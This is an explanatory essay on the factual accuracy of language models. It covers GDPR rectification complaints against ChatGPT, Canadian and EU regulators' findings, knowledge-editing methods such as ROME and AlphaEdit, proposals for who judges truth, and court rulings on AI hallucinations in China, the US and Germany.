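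2. The model trained on statements about new aliases, without any questions. All of these statements were correct. A third of them carried the tag that had been reliable, a third the one that had been unreliable, and a third a completely new tag.

The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when the statement had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. The effect was small but statistically significant, and stronger in larger models. In a more direct test, which asked who an alias was, the model did better on statements with the new tag than on those with the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained.

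Markers also help when a question has several valid answers. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about where news articles came from. It suggests doing the same with dates, so that a model could tell which president a question refers to. With a date attached, a page giving Karsholm's 2019 population could stay in the corpus without misleading the model about the current population.

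Deleting a known and dangerous falsehood, such as a wrong drug dose, is probably better than marking it, because even explicit warnings on false documents often failed to stop models from learning the false claims. Marking suits text whose accuracy is uncertain, since the model can still learn from a true page that a checker would have rejected. But a source marker doesn't identify individual errors, and a group of websites that copy one another might look reliable because they agree.

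An accuracy rule still encourages developers to delete data. A false claim lowers the percentage of true statements in the corpus even when its source is clearly marked, while deleting 5% of the true statements barely changes that percentage.

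## Can a false fact be corrected once a model has learned it?

A developer can usually stop a model from repeating a particular falsehood, but no current method reliably corrects both the falsehood inside the model and everything that follows from it. Changing the model's parameters often fixes the direct answer and leaves related answers wrong. Web search and output filters are more dependable but leave the model unchanged. EU law entitles people to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and whether a fix that leaves the model unchanged is enough is an open legal question.

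### A right designed for databases

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Article 5(1)(d) requires this data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Whether data counts as inaccurate depends on what the organisation uses it for. Article 16 adds a right to rectification, which lets people demand that inaccurate data about them be corrected, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. An organisation that breaches either article can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

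The accuracy principle applies to ordinary chatbots as well as the high-risk systems covered by Article 10 of the AI Act. Unlike Article 10, though, it covers only personal data, so a model that gives a false account of Roman concrete doesn't breach anyone's right to rectification.

If the Karsholm town hall website wrongly gives Mayor Maren's birthday as 14 May, she can ask for a correction and a clerk will change one field. A language model that gives the wrong date has no such field to change. It may have learned the date from a newspaper, or it may have learned no date and generated one.

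### The birthday and the murder that never happened

The privacy group noyb has brought two complaints that test the right against ChatGPT. It filed the first in Austria on 29 April 2024, for a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, arguing that correction was impossible. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing the man's name, but only by blocking everything else about him too. noyb also objected that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it held about him or where it came from.

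The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns a much worse error. A Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the invented story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. He told noyb he was most scared that someone could read it and believe it.

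In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search. noyb agrees that the chatbot stopped calling the man a murderer once it began to look people up. But it still wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, because the false information may remain in the system. In noyb's view, the man can't be certain it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

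Neither case has produced a decision. The Austrian authority first tried to broker a settlement. According to *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's log of the proceedings, the authority concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the case alone, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units in January 2025. *Artificial Intelligence*, noyb's list of its cases, still showed the Austrian complaint as pending two years and five months after filing. The DPC also became lead authority for the Norwegian complaint, which noyb listed as pending after a year and eight months.

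A settlement in a different case gives some idea of what the Data Protection Commission (DPC) has accepted so far. A Dutch complainant asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it used in training, and later objected to that use. According to the DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data is not indexed by person. It could search the data for something specific, such as a verified email address, but this would not find every mention of the complainant. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs. The DPC treated the dispute as resolved after the complainant did not reply, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI's answer was sufficient. The case also concerned access and objection, not rectification.

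Accuracy does not seem to have been prominent in the Data Protection Commission's other work on AI. Its 2026 report on five years of supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, has sections on six data protection topics, including transparency and data minimisation, but none on accuracy.

### Is the false fact in the data, the model or the answer?

Regulators disagree about whether a language model itself contains personal data, and the answer determines what a company has to correct. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a model does not store personal data. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities coordinate, held in Opinion 28/2024 that a model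 trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must examine each case.

noyb takes the strictest position, that the GDPR applies to data inside the system as much as to data that users see. This is plausible for a date that the model has learned and gives consistently. It is harder to apply to hallucinations. When DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai three different birthdays, for example, there was apparently no stored date to correct. Writing in October 2026, Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, stress that hallucinations are not copies of incorrect training data. They also ask whether every invented statement about a real person is personal data in the first place, and think it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

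If they are right about where such statements come from, a rule requiring accurate training data would have done little to help the Norwegian man. Probably no web page accused him of murder, and every page about his children and home town may have been correct.

An EDPB task force on ChatGPT focused on the model's output. According to the law firm William Fry, the task force held that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not to provide accurate information, but that users may take invented answers for fact. The task force welcomed measures that make users aware of this. However, Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reports that the task force found these measures "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", so a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't satisfy that principle.

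Developers can use the reference to purpose, though, to argue for keeping inaccurate pages in their training data. If a company uses a page only to teach a model how people write, a wrong birthday on it hardly matters, and the duty of accuracy would apply mainly to the model's answers.

### What Canadian regulators accepted

The fullest official account of how OpenAI handles corrections comes from Canada, where privacy law contains similar duties. One federal and three provincial regulators investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began. Their findings appeared in May 2026 in OIPC Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (2026), which describes the following procedure:

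1. The person sends OpenAI the false statement, with links to the chats and enough detail to show that it is wrong.
2. OpenAI checks that the information relates to that person and not to a namesake.
3. It tests whether the model does output the statement.
4. It assesses the case individually, taking into account whether the person is a public figure.
5. It may try to fine-tune the model. If it can't correct the error that way, it adds verified details such as the person's name to a blocklist, and filters stop ChatGPT from answering questions about them.

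OpenAI can now prompt the model to search the web when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction. For public figures, it can also block a single detail instead of the whole name. If these measures had existed in early 2024, OpenAI could have blocked the wrong birthday of the complainant in the Austrian case without blocking his name.

The regulators accepted that OpenAI might find it almost impossible to guarantee that a known falsehood never reappears. They mainly criticized the company for neither correcting nor blocking information it can't link to the person making the request, a frequent problem for people with common names. OpenAI gave them no figures on how often this happens. Still, the regulators thought that web search, together with the older measures, gave people an adequate way to correct what ChatGPT says about them. The federal commissioner classed this part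 of the complaint as conditionally resolved, while Quebec's regulator judges such requests case by case.

On accuracy itself, the federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators found that OpenAI had broken the law. The company's own tests had put GPT-4 at roughly 70% to 80% accuracy across nine subjects and GPT-3.5 about 19 percentage points lower. But OpenAI had never measured the general accuracy of what these models stated about individuals. The law doesn't demand perfection, and the regulators named birthday invitations as a use for which less accuracy is needed than for assessing a housing application. (Mayor Maren's guests might disagree.)

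The regulators also considered social media and discussion forums poorly suited to training a model that answers factual questions, because so much of what people post about each other is opinion or wrong. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI addressed this by building a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details before pretraining, rather than by checking the posts for accuracy.

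Masking protects privacy and prevents a model from learning false claims about private people, but it removes true claims just as effectively. Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that a base model trained on masked data will guess more, so masking improves accuracy only if later training teaches the model to look things up or decline to answer.

### How to edit one fact

Researchers use knowledge editing to try to change one fact in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) divides the methods into those that alter the parameters holding a fact and those that keep new facts in an external memory.

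The best-known method of altering parameters is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To locate a fact before editing it, they ran a model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and recorded its internal vectors, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. They then added noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model could no longer answer "Paris", and restored the recorded vectors one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The strongest effects came from the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

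ROME treats part of such a layer as a store of keys and values. The key, k, is the vector that represents the subject, here Ilse Maren. The layer multiplies it by a matrix of parameters, W, and the result, Wk, is the value, which carries information about her to later layers. To change her birthday from 14 May to 14 March, the method takes three steps:

1. It computes k by running the name through the model in several contexts and averaging the results.
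2. It searches for a new value, v, that makes the model answer "14 March".
3. It replaces W with a matrix W′ that turns k into v and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v − Wk is the correction that the layer's output needs. C is a matrix that summarises which keys the layer usually receives, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. It steers the change away from directions that many other subjects use. For the key x of some other subject, the edit adds the same correction multiplied by

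kᵀC⁻¹x / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This fraction is 1 for Maren's own key. For everyone else it should be close to zero.

A real key has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose Maren's key is (1, 0) and her predecessor's is (0.6, 0.8), which overlap perhaps because both people were mayors of Karsholm. If C weights all directions equally, the fraction for the predecessor is 0.6, so 60% of a correction meant for Maren also applies to him. If C gives the predecessor's direction ten times the weight of the direction at right angles to it, the fraction falls to about 9%.

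AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, aims to reduce that share to zero. It uses a projection, P, which removes from a vector whatever lies along the protected keys, so that Px = 0 for each of them. Without a further term that keeps the change small, the update for one fact is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk)

| How the edit treats the predecessor's key | Correction that reaches Maren | Correction that reaches her predecessor |
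|---|---|---|
| No special protection | 100% | 60% |
| ROME, with ten times the weight on his direction | 100% | 9% |
| AlphaEdit's projection | 100% | 0% |

In this example, AlphaEdit's change to the matrix is 25% larger than the unprotected one, because it can use only the part of Maren's key that her predecessor's key doesn't share. The more two keys overlap, the larger the change becomes. If a dentist in another town were also named Ilse Maren, her key might be nearly the same as the mayor's, and an edit would then either change both birthdays or disturb the layer badly. In a real model, other facts use every direction to some extent, so AlphaEdit restricts its change to the directions they use least.

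MEMIT, a successor to ROME by the same group, spreads the change over several layers and calculates the edits for many facts together. Its developers inserted up to 10,000 facts at once. Fang and colleagues report that adding their projection to MEMIT and similar methods improved performance by more than a third on average.

These results show that the arithmetic can edit a fact, but not that researchers have found where a model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that restoring vectors was a poor way to predict which layers were best to edit. An edit may therefore override a fact in one place while traces of it remain elsewhere.

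### Do the consequences follow?

Correcting Maren's birthday should also change other answers. Her star sign changes from Taurus to Pisces. If a resident asks in April whether the mayor has had her birthday yet this year, the answer changes from no to yes. If a program calculates these answers from a date in a database, correcting the date updates them automatically. An edited model may still give the old answers, because it may have learned them separately or may produce them without using the edited layer.

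RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses about 5,000 edits to test whether logically related facts change as they should when a fact is edited, whether the edit also works for other names of the subject, and whether unrelated facts stay the same. Existing editing methods often failed to change the model's knowledge consistently. Putting the new fact in the prompt, a simple alternative that doesn't change the model's parameters, got the best results.

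MQuAKE, introduced by Zhong, Wu and colleagues in the same year, uses questions that require several facts in sequence. If an edit gives a country a new prime minister, the model should also change its answer when asked whom the prime minister is married to. Before any edit, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, answered about 43% of the multi-step questions correctly. After MEMIT had changed the underlying facts, the model gave answers consistent with the edits to only about 8% of the questions, even though it almost always recalled the edited facts when asked directly.

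This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that mechanistic edits rarely give a model a coherent account of a claim. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (June 2026) works out which other facts should change with an edit, and finds that editing methods still do significantly worse on those than on the edited fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) also warns of the opposite failure, in which a model applies the new knowledge where it doesn't belong.

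Who the fact is about may also matter. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that updating popular knowledge spreads more errors. If this holds generally, correcting a fact about a celebrity is riskier for the rest of the model than correcting one about a small-town mayor. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) proposes predicting ripple effects in advance from how entangled the model's representations of different facts are. This entanglement is the problem of the two mayors' overlapping keys on a larger scale.

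### Why early scores were too high

Early papers often reported that nearly all edits succeeded, partly because they tested artificial changes, such as making a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, instead of correcting mistakes the model actually made. A good score after editing proved little if the model already knew some of the answers.

*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested seven editing techniques on HalluEditBench, a benchmark of more than 6,000 real hallucinations in nine domains, collected by finding questions that each model got wrong. Some techniques that had scored close to 100% on older benchmarks corrected far fewer of these errors. The methods that did best on the direct question, which included putting the fact in the prompt, tended to have other weaknesses, such as changing the answer when a user disputed it. On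 questions that required reasoning from the corrected fact, several techniques left the model no better than before, and sometimes worse.

The scoring method was also at fault. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues criticised teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens while the model is still answering. If the right answer is "14 March 1961", the tester feeds the model "14" after its first token, whatever it wrote, and then "March", so an early mistake can't affect the rest of the answer. The test also stops the answer once it reaches the length of the correct one. In ordinary use, a model might write "14 March 1961" and then add "although some sources give 14 May", which this scoring would miss.

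Corrections succeeded less than 40% of the time when models wrote their own answers to ordinary questions, compared with more than 95% in earlier reports. The lower figure is the relevant one for a rectification request, because ChatGPT isn't given part of the correct answer when a user asks it a question.

Tests of whether an edit damages other facts may have similar problems. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) questions the standard measures. The claim that AlphaEdit and competing methods leave other knowledge intact depends on these measures.

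### One correction or a thousand

A company with millions of users would have to handle many correction requests, and edits interfere with one another. Yang and colleagues found that current methods failed drastically after only 1,000 successive edits. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that repeated edits can reduce performance on unrelated tasks such as reasoning and summarising.

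Many edits together can change a model's answers about unrelated facts, even if each edit has only a small effect on them. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated fact by 1% of the amount needed to change the model's answer, in a random direction. The shifts partly cancel out, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of edits, reaching about 10% of that amount after 100 edits, 32% after 1,000 and 100% after 10,000. In a real model, the shifts vary in size and are probably not independent, so it could fail after fewer or more edits.

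Fine-tuning is an alternative to editing, and OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it may try this first. Fine-tuning can also have side effects. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger tested models fine-tuned on thousands of documents about a single false claim. The models scored about the same as before on three standard benchmarks but became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Training on true documents may do less harm, although Tian and Rizoiu found that some models still made wrong decisions after correction had restored their answers to direct questions.

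In *WikiBigEdit* (2025), Thede and colleagues tested correction with more than 500,000 questions based on real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Specialised editing methods did poorly over long sequences of updates. Giving the model relevant facts from an outside store worked better but required extra computation for each answer.

### Which remedy would satisfy the mayor?

With retrieval, the corrected fact is in an ordinary document that people can inspect and change. The model reads this document before answering and can cite it, so readers can check the answer.

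But retrieval only works if the search runs and finds the right page. If the newspaper that printed 14 May is still online, ChatGPT may find that instead. A company that builds its own product on the model may not use web search at all, and then the old answer can return.

Blocking is more predictable, but it doesn't provide the right date. Legally, it resembles erasure more than rectification. Residents of Karsholm who asked for the mayor's birthday would get no answer, and if the blocklist contained her name, they would get no answers about her budget or voting record either.

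The table shows how the DPC or a court might judge each remedy. The verdicts are an interpretation of Articles 5 and 16, and no authority has yet settled these questions.

| Remedy | What it changes | What residents would get | Rectification, if only outputs count as her data? | Rectification, if the model also holds her data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a corrected corpus | All parameters | 14 March, if enough pages give it | Yes, if the answer is right | Probably |
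| Fine-tuning | Potentially all parameters | Usually 14 March, with possible side effects | Probably | Uncertain |
| Knowledge editing | Parameters in one or a few layers | Often 14 March, though related answers may still assume May | Partly | Uncertain |
| Retrieval | The text the model reads before answering | 14 March, when search finds the right page | Yes, as long as it works | No |
| Blocking the birthday | The output filter | No date | Doubtful, since she asked for the right one | No |
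| Blocking her name | The input and output filters | No answers about the mayor | Doubtful, and it also blocks true information | No |

Retraining comes closest to satisfying noyb, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer. If the company deletes the pages that say 14 May and too few others give the date, the new model may invent another date, such as 2 August. Retraining is also far too expensive to do for each request. But developers regularly train new models anyway. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, both before the Canadian investigation had finished. A correction to the training data could therefore take effect in the next model, and the company could use retrieval or block the wrong date in the meantime.

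That would be a reasonable way to read the GDPR's requirement to take every reasonable step. Someone would still have to test whether the correction worked, and one question in one chat isn't enough. If a model gives the wrong birthday in 1% of its answers, a tester who asks ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no error, while 1,000 residents who ask once each will get about ten wrong dates. A regulator could require the company to ask several hundred times in different wordings, with search switched on and off, and to include indirect questions, such as whether the mayor has had her birthday yet.

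## Who decides which facts are accurate?

No authority now rules on whether each statement in a training corpus is true, and for many statements none could. An inspector can check a date of birth but not a claim that economists dispute. Courts have begun to rule on individual false answers from AI systems. They have mostly decided these cases based on who had to prove what or whether the company took reasonable care, so they have not had to judge the training data.

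### Four kinds of claim

Whether an inspector could rule on a claim depends on how anyone would find out that it was wrong.

| Kind of claim | Example | Could a data inspector rule on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Settled and checkable | Ilse Maren was born on 14 March 1961 | Yes, from the birth register |
| Uncertain among experts | A higher minimum wage reduces employment | No, but she could check a report of what economists think |
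| Changing over time | Karsholm has 48,200 inhabitants | Yes, if the page has a date and the rule specifies which date counts |
| Mixed with values | The mayor wasted public money on a swimming pool | Only on the factual part, such as what the pool cost |

Evans and colleagues treat a question as settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree, even if doing so takes years of training. People may still dispute the answer in public. Their example is evolution, where the evidence is clear but powerful interests want a different verdict. If an inspector classed every publicly disputed fact as uncertain, anyone who could start a controversy could get a settled fact reclassified.

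One proposal for uncertain questions is to penalise overconfidence. An AI system that flatly denies that a high minimum wage reduces employment would fail, while one that calls a large effect unlikely and mentions the disagreement would pass. This standard is sensible for a model's answers, but it would damage a training corpus by removing most newspaper columns about the minimum wage, on both sides of the debate.

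Expert opinion also changes. Evans and colleagues mention the claim that covid-19 is airborne, which a public health agency would have found hard to verify in mid-2020. An inspector who followed official advice at the time might have deleted pages that turned out to be accurate.

German courts have a method for claims that mix facts with values. The regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), explains that a statement is factual if evidence could show it to be right or wrong, while an opinion is neither true nor false. If the facts and the evaluation in a statement can't be separated and the evaluation dominates, the whole statement counts as an opinion. The court can still examine the facts on which the opinion rests, just as an inspector could check the cost of the swimming pool.

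### The possible judges

Regulators can demand documents and impose penalties, but they have mostly judged procedures, such as whether a provider checked its data at all. They can also be slow. The European authorities have not yet decided the complaint about a single date of birth.

Courts hear both sides, publish reasons and allow appeals. The Munich court ruled fairly quickly, less than four months after the first complaint letter. But it needed 92 numbered paragraphs to deal with ten contested statements, and a large corpus contains billions of statements.

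Expert bodies do best where they already maintain a reference work, as in medicine. A panel of economists would split over the minimum wage.

Paid annotators can work through far more text, but they sometimes disagree with one another. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) cites early evidence that annotators find assertive answers more believable and prefer answers that match their existing beliefs. It adds that companies are often secretive about this work, so outsiders can't tell whose idea of the truth a model has learned.

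Wikipedia's editors check whether a reliable published source supports a statement, so they don't have to decide for themselves whether it is true. Evans and colleagues praise Wikipedia for absorbing new information quickly and drawing on varied expertise. Using it to filter fine-tuning text has also worked well. But most people have no Wikipedia page, and on political subjects editors argue instead about which newspapers count as reliable.

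Developers make most decisions about which facts are accurate today, and only they have full access to the training data. They also have the clearest conflict of interest. In the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), Wachter argues that current incentives favour limiting liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful.

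The choice of judge hardly matters for a claim about the mayor's birthday, because any competent judge would check the birth register, but it may determine whether a claim about the minimum wage is judged accurate.

### True statements and political bias

A judge who approved only uncontroversial facts might still affect a model's politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this with reward models, which they trained to score true statements above false ones instead of predicting people's preferences. The statements came from four collections:

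- TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions.
- FEVER, which contains claims about people, places and other entities based on Wikipedia.
- SciQ, a set of science questions.
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini generated.

The researchers trained reward models from three sizes of the open model Pythia, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on four datasets. They trained each of the 12 combinations of model and data five times, using different splits of the data. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair gave a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic.

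The left-leaning statements had a higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models, trained on human preferences, also leaned left.

Political content in the collections can't explain the lean, because the researchers removed it before the training runs described above. They had found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. The lean could come from style if false statements and right-leaning ones both used words like "not" more often, because a reward model could then learn to penalise the word. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the generated facts, but its results had no clear relationship to the larger models' results on the other three collections. Style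 may therefore explain part of the lean, and the source of the rest is unknown.

The left-leaning and right-leaning political statements may also differ in accuracy. If GPT-3.5 gave the left-leaning statements better supporting facts, a reward model that accurately scores truth should rate them higher. The results by topic don't fit this explanation very well. The truth-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and only slightly left on climate change, where the science is well established. They leaned right on the death penalty and slightly right on taxation.

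The study covers small models and uses an American idea of left and right. It also examines only reward models, so it doesn't show that a chatbot trained with one would give left-leaning answers. Still, it gives a regulator reason to test for political effects even when every approved statement is true. This matters particularly for the US federal purchasing rules, which call for models that are both truth-seeking and neutral.

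### Certifiers, adjudicators and the risk of capture

Evans and colleagues propose that institutions judge whether AI systems have made "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Developers would decide how to avoid them. The institution would have to decide how likely a statement is to be false, given everything now known, and whether a comparable system could have realised this when the statement was made.

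In one version, human evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems each give the statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1. The statement counts as negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a chatbot gives Maren's birthday as 14 May. The evaluators have seen the birth register and score the answer at 0.01. If the benchmark systems know only the newspaper that printed the wrong date, they might score it at 0.7, and the answer is false but not negligent. If they have better sources and score it at 0.1, the answer is negligent.

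The standard rises as the benchmark systems improve, without a change in the law. It doesn't depend on the ability of the chatbot being examined, so a company can't avoid it by deploying a weak one.

Two kinds of institution could apply the standard. A certifier tests a system before release, so it needs full access to the system and a guarantee that the company will deploy the same one. An adjudicator rules on complaints after release, so it needs records of what the system stated and in what context, and the capacity to handle a great many complaints. Neither has to inspect the training data, although Evans and colleagues list curated texts among the ways to build a truthful system.

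Their main worry is political capture. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, whose early rulings might serve as precedents or as a guide to which AI systems to trust in later evaluations, so their bias could continue to affect decisions after that government left office. Captured adjudicators could censor individual claims, and captured certifiers could require AI systems to be "brainwashed".

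To reduce the danger, Evans and colleagues propose that judges publish their reasoning, treat many verdicts as provisional and avoid relying heavily on precedent. They would also let an AI system express almost any view with a suitable caveat. For example, it could suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. Users might come to ignore these caveats, as they ignore terms of service, but the researchers expect irritated customers to push developers to use fewer.

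These safeguards work less well for training data. An adjudicator can reverse a ruling and allow a statement again the same day, but if developers have deleted the pages that supported it, their models may not learn it until the next training run.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues argue for a binding duty on companies that provide language models. They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning confident, plausible answers that contain small errors, misleading references or biased information. They worry less about obvious hallucinations, because subtle mistakes can convince even experts. The harm to science, education and public debate accumulates over many answers. Defamation and privacy laws fit this harm poorly because a slightly oversimplified account of the French Revolution, for example, harms no particular person.

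In "Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?", Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell searched EU law for duties to tell the truth and found few. Most apply only to certain professions, sectors or state institutions, and they tend to be vague. The paper proposes a new duty for providers of general-purpose models and of commercial products built on them. These providers would have to align their systems with the truth through open and democratic processes, and draw on several representative sources.

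Wachter and colleagues point out that developers often treat a model's output as true if it agrees with the training data, so a model can score well by repeating what is common there. They don't think more or better data alone will solve the problem. Eliminating errors before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge, and they doubt that anyone could compile one.

The proposal is vulnerable to capture, because a government would want to control the "public governance of truth" that Wachter calls for. Democratic procedures give a decision legitimacy, but a vote can't establish whether the minimum wage reduces employment. The proposal would also be hard to enforce. The researchers themselves say the harms of careless speech are difficult to measure, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had caused them or that a remedy had worked. A duty to use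 varied sources and show uncertainty would be easier to enforce than a duty to be accurate.

The most promising legal route they found starts from a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. A Munich court has since gone further, while courts in China and the United States have rejected claims over false answers.

### Three courts and three false answers

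In 2025, a user in China asked a chatbot about university admissions and got wrong information about a campus. Sixth Tone, a news site, reports that the chatbot kept giving the same answer when he challenged it. It then generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the answer was wrong and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explains the court's reasoning. The promise didn't bind the company, because an AI system can't make legal commitments and the company hadn't used it to make one. The court also classed the chatbot as a service, so strict liability for defective products didn't apply, and the user had to show that the company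 was at fault.

The court rejected the plaintiff's claim. It read the Interim Measures as requiring companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy, but not to guarantee correct answers. It found that the company had displayed clear warnings and used industry-standard safeguards. The plaintiff had also suffered no actual harm. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG calls the Chinese approach strict on illegal content and "pragmatic on accuracy".

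The court gave the company credit for completing the national security filings and assessments. This is weak evidence that the company took care to get facts right, because the standards behind that process mostly test for prohibited content.

The American case, Walters v. OpenAI, concerned a more damaging falsehood. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on what Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, describes as three independent grounds:

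1. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen the warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things.
2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
3. He could not recover damages, having admitted that he suffered no actual loss.

Courts usually judge fault by asking what a reasonable publisher with typical skill and experience would have done. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters offered no evidence of what that standard required, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing model errors. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to hallucinate. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* recounts the court's reply that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been.

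Two related publishing companies sued Google in Munich over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. When someone typed the name of their online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then answered yes and connected the publishers with unrelated companies. On 28 May 2026, the court issued an interim injunction against most of the contested statements. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court didn't need to find Google at fault to issue this kind of injunction.

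The court did not investigate each claim to find out whether it was true. It relied largely on rules about which side had to substantiate it:

| Claim in the overview | Who had to substantiate their position? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The publishers are connected with certain dubious companies | The publishers gave a sworn statement denying it, and Google offered no real rebuttal | Treated as untrue and banned |
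| They demand money from customers who have already paid, and ignore letters | Google, because the claims were damaging; anonymous customer reviews were not enough | Treated as untrue and banned |
| They work with a debt collection firm | The publishers, because the claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden; their sworn statement didn't cover it | Not banned |
| They are known for dubious business practices | An opinion, but one based on the false connection | Banned |

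The judgment describes some of the claims as untrue "in procedural terms", which is narrower than finding them false, so the publishers may still have ignored some letters. Treating such claims as untrue is a fair way to settle a dispute between two parties, but it would be a poor way to label training data. A developer that used the judgment as a list of falsehoods would delete statements that nobody had disproved and keep one that may be wrong.

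The decision is not final, and Security Management reports that Google will appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees similar reasoning in rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question for Germany.

The courts also differed on warnings, which counted in the company's favour in Hangzhou and Georgia. In Munich, Google argued that users know they should check AI answers, but the court found no warning of unreliability in the overview's text and held that users' ability to check a false statement doesn't excuse it. In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai concludes from these cases and one other that courts increasingly hold providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucination. The courts do ask whether providers managed that risk, but the provider won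 in both Hangzhou and Georgia.

### What a test of reasonable care asks

None of the three courts based its decision on whether the training data was accurate. The Hangzhou and Georgia courts considered what the company had done to prevent errors, how this compared with the rest of the industry, and whether it had warned users. In Hangzhou, the required level of care also depended on the use, and was higher for health care or psychological counselling. The Munich court said Google could have compared the overview with the pages it was based on, and had not done so even after the publishers complained.

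That comparison shows whether an answer matches its sources, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the start-up Oumi found that 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct ones. A strict comparison would also flag those unsupported answers, and it would pass an overview that repeated a newspaper's mistake.

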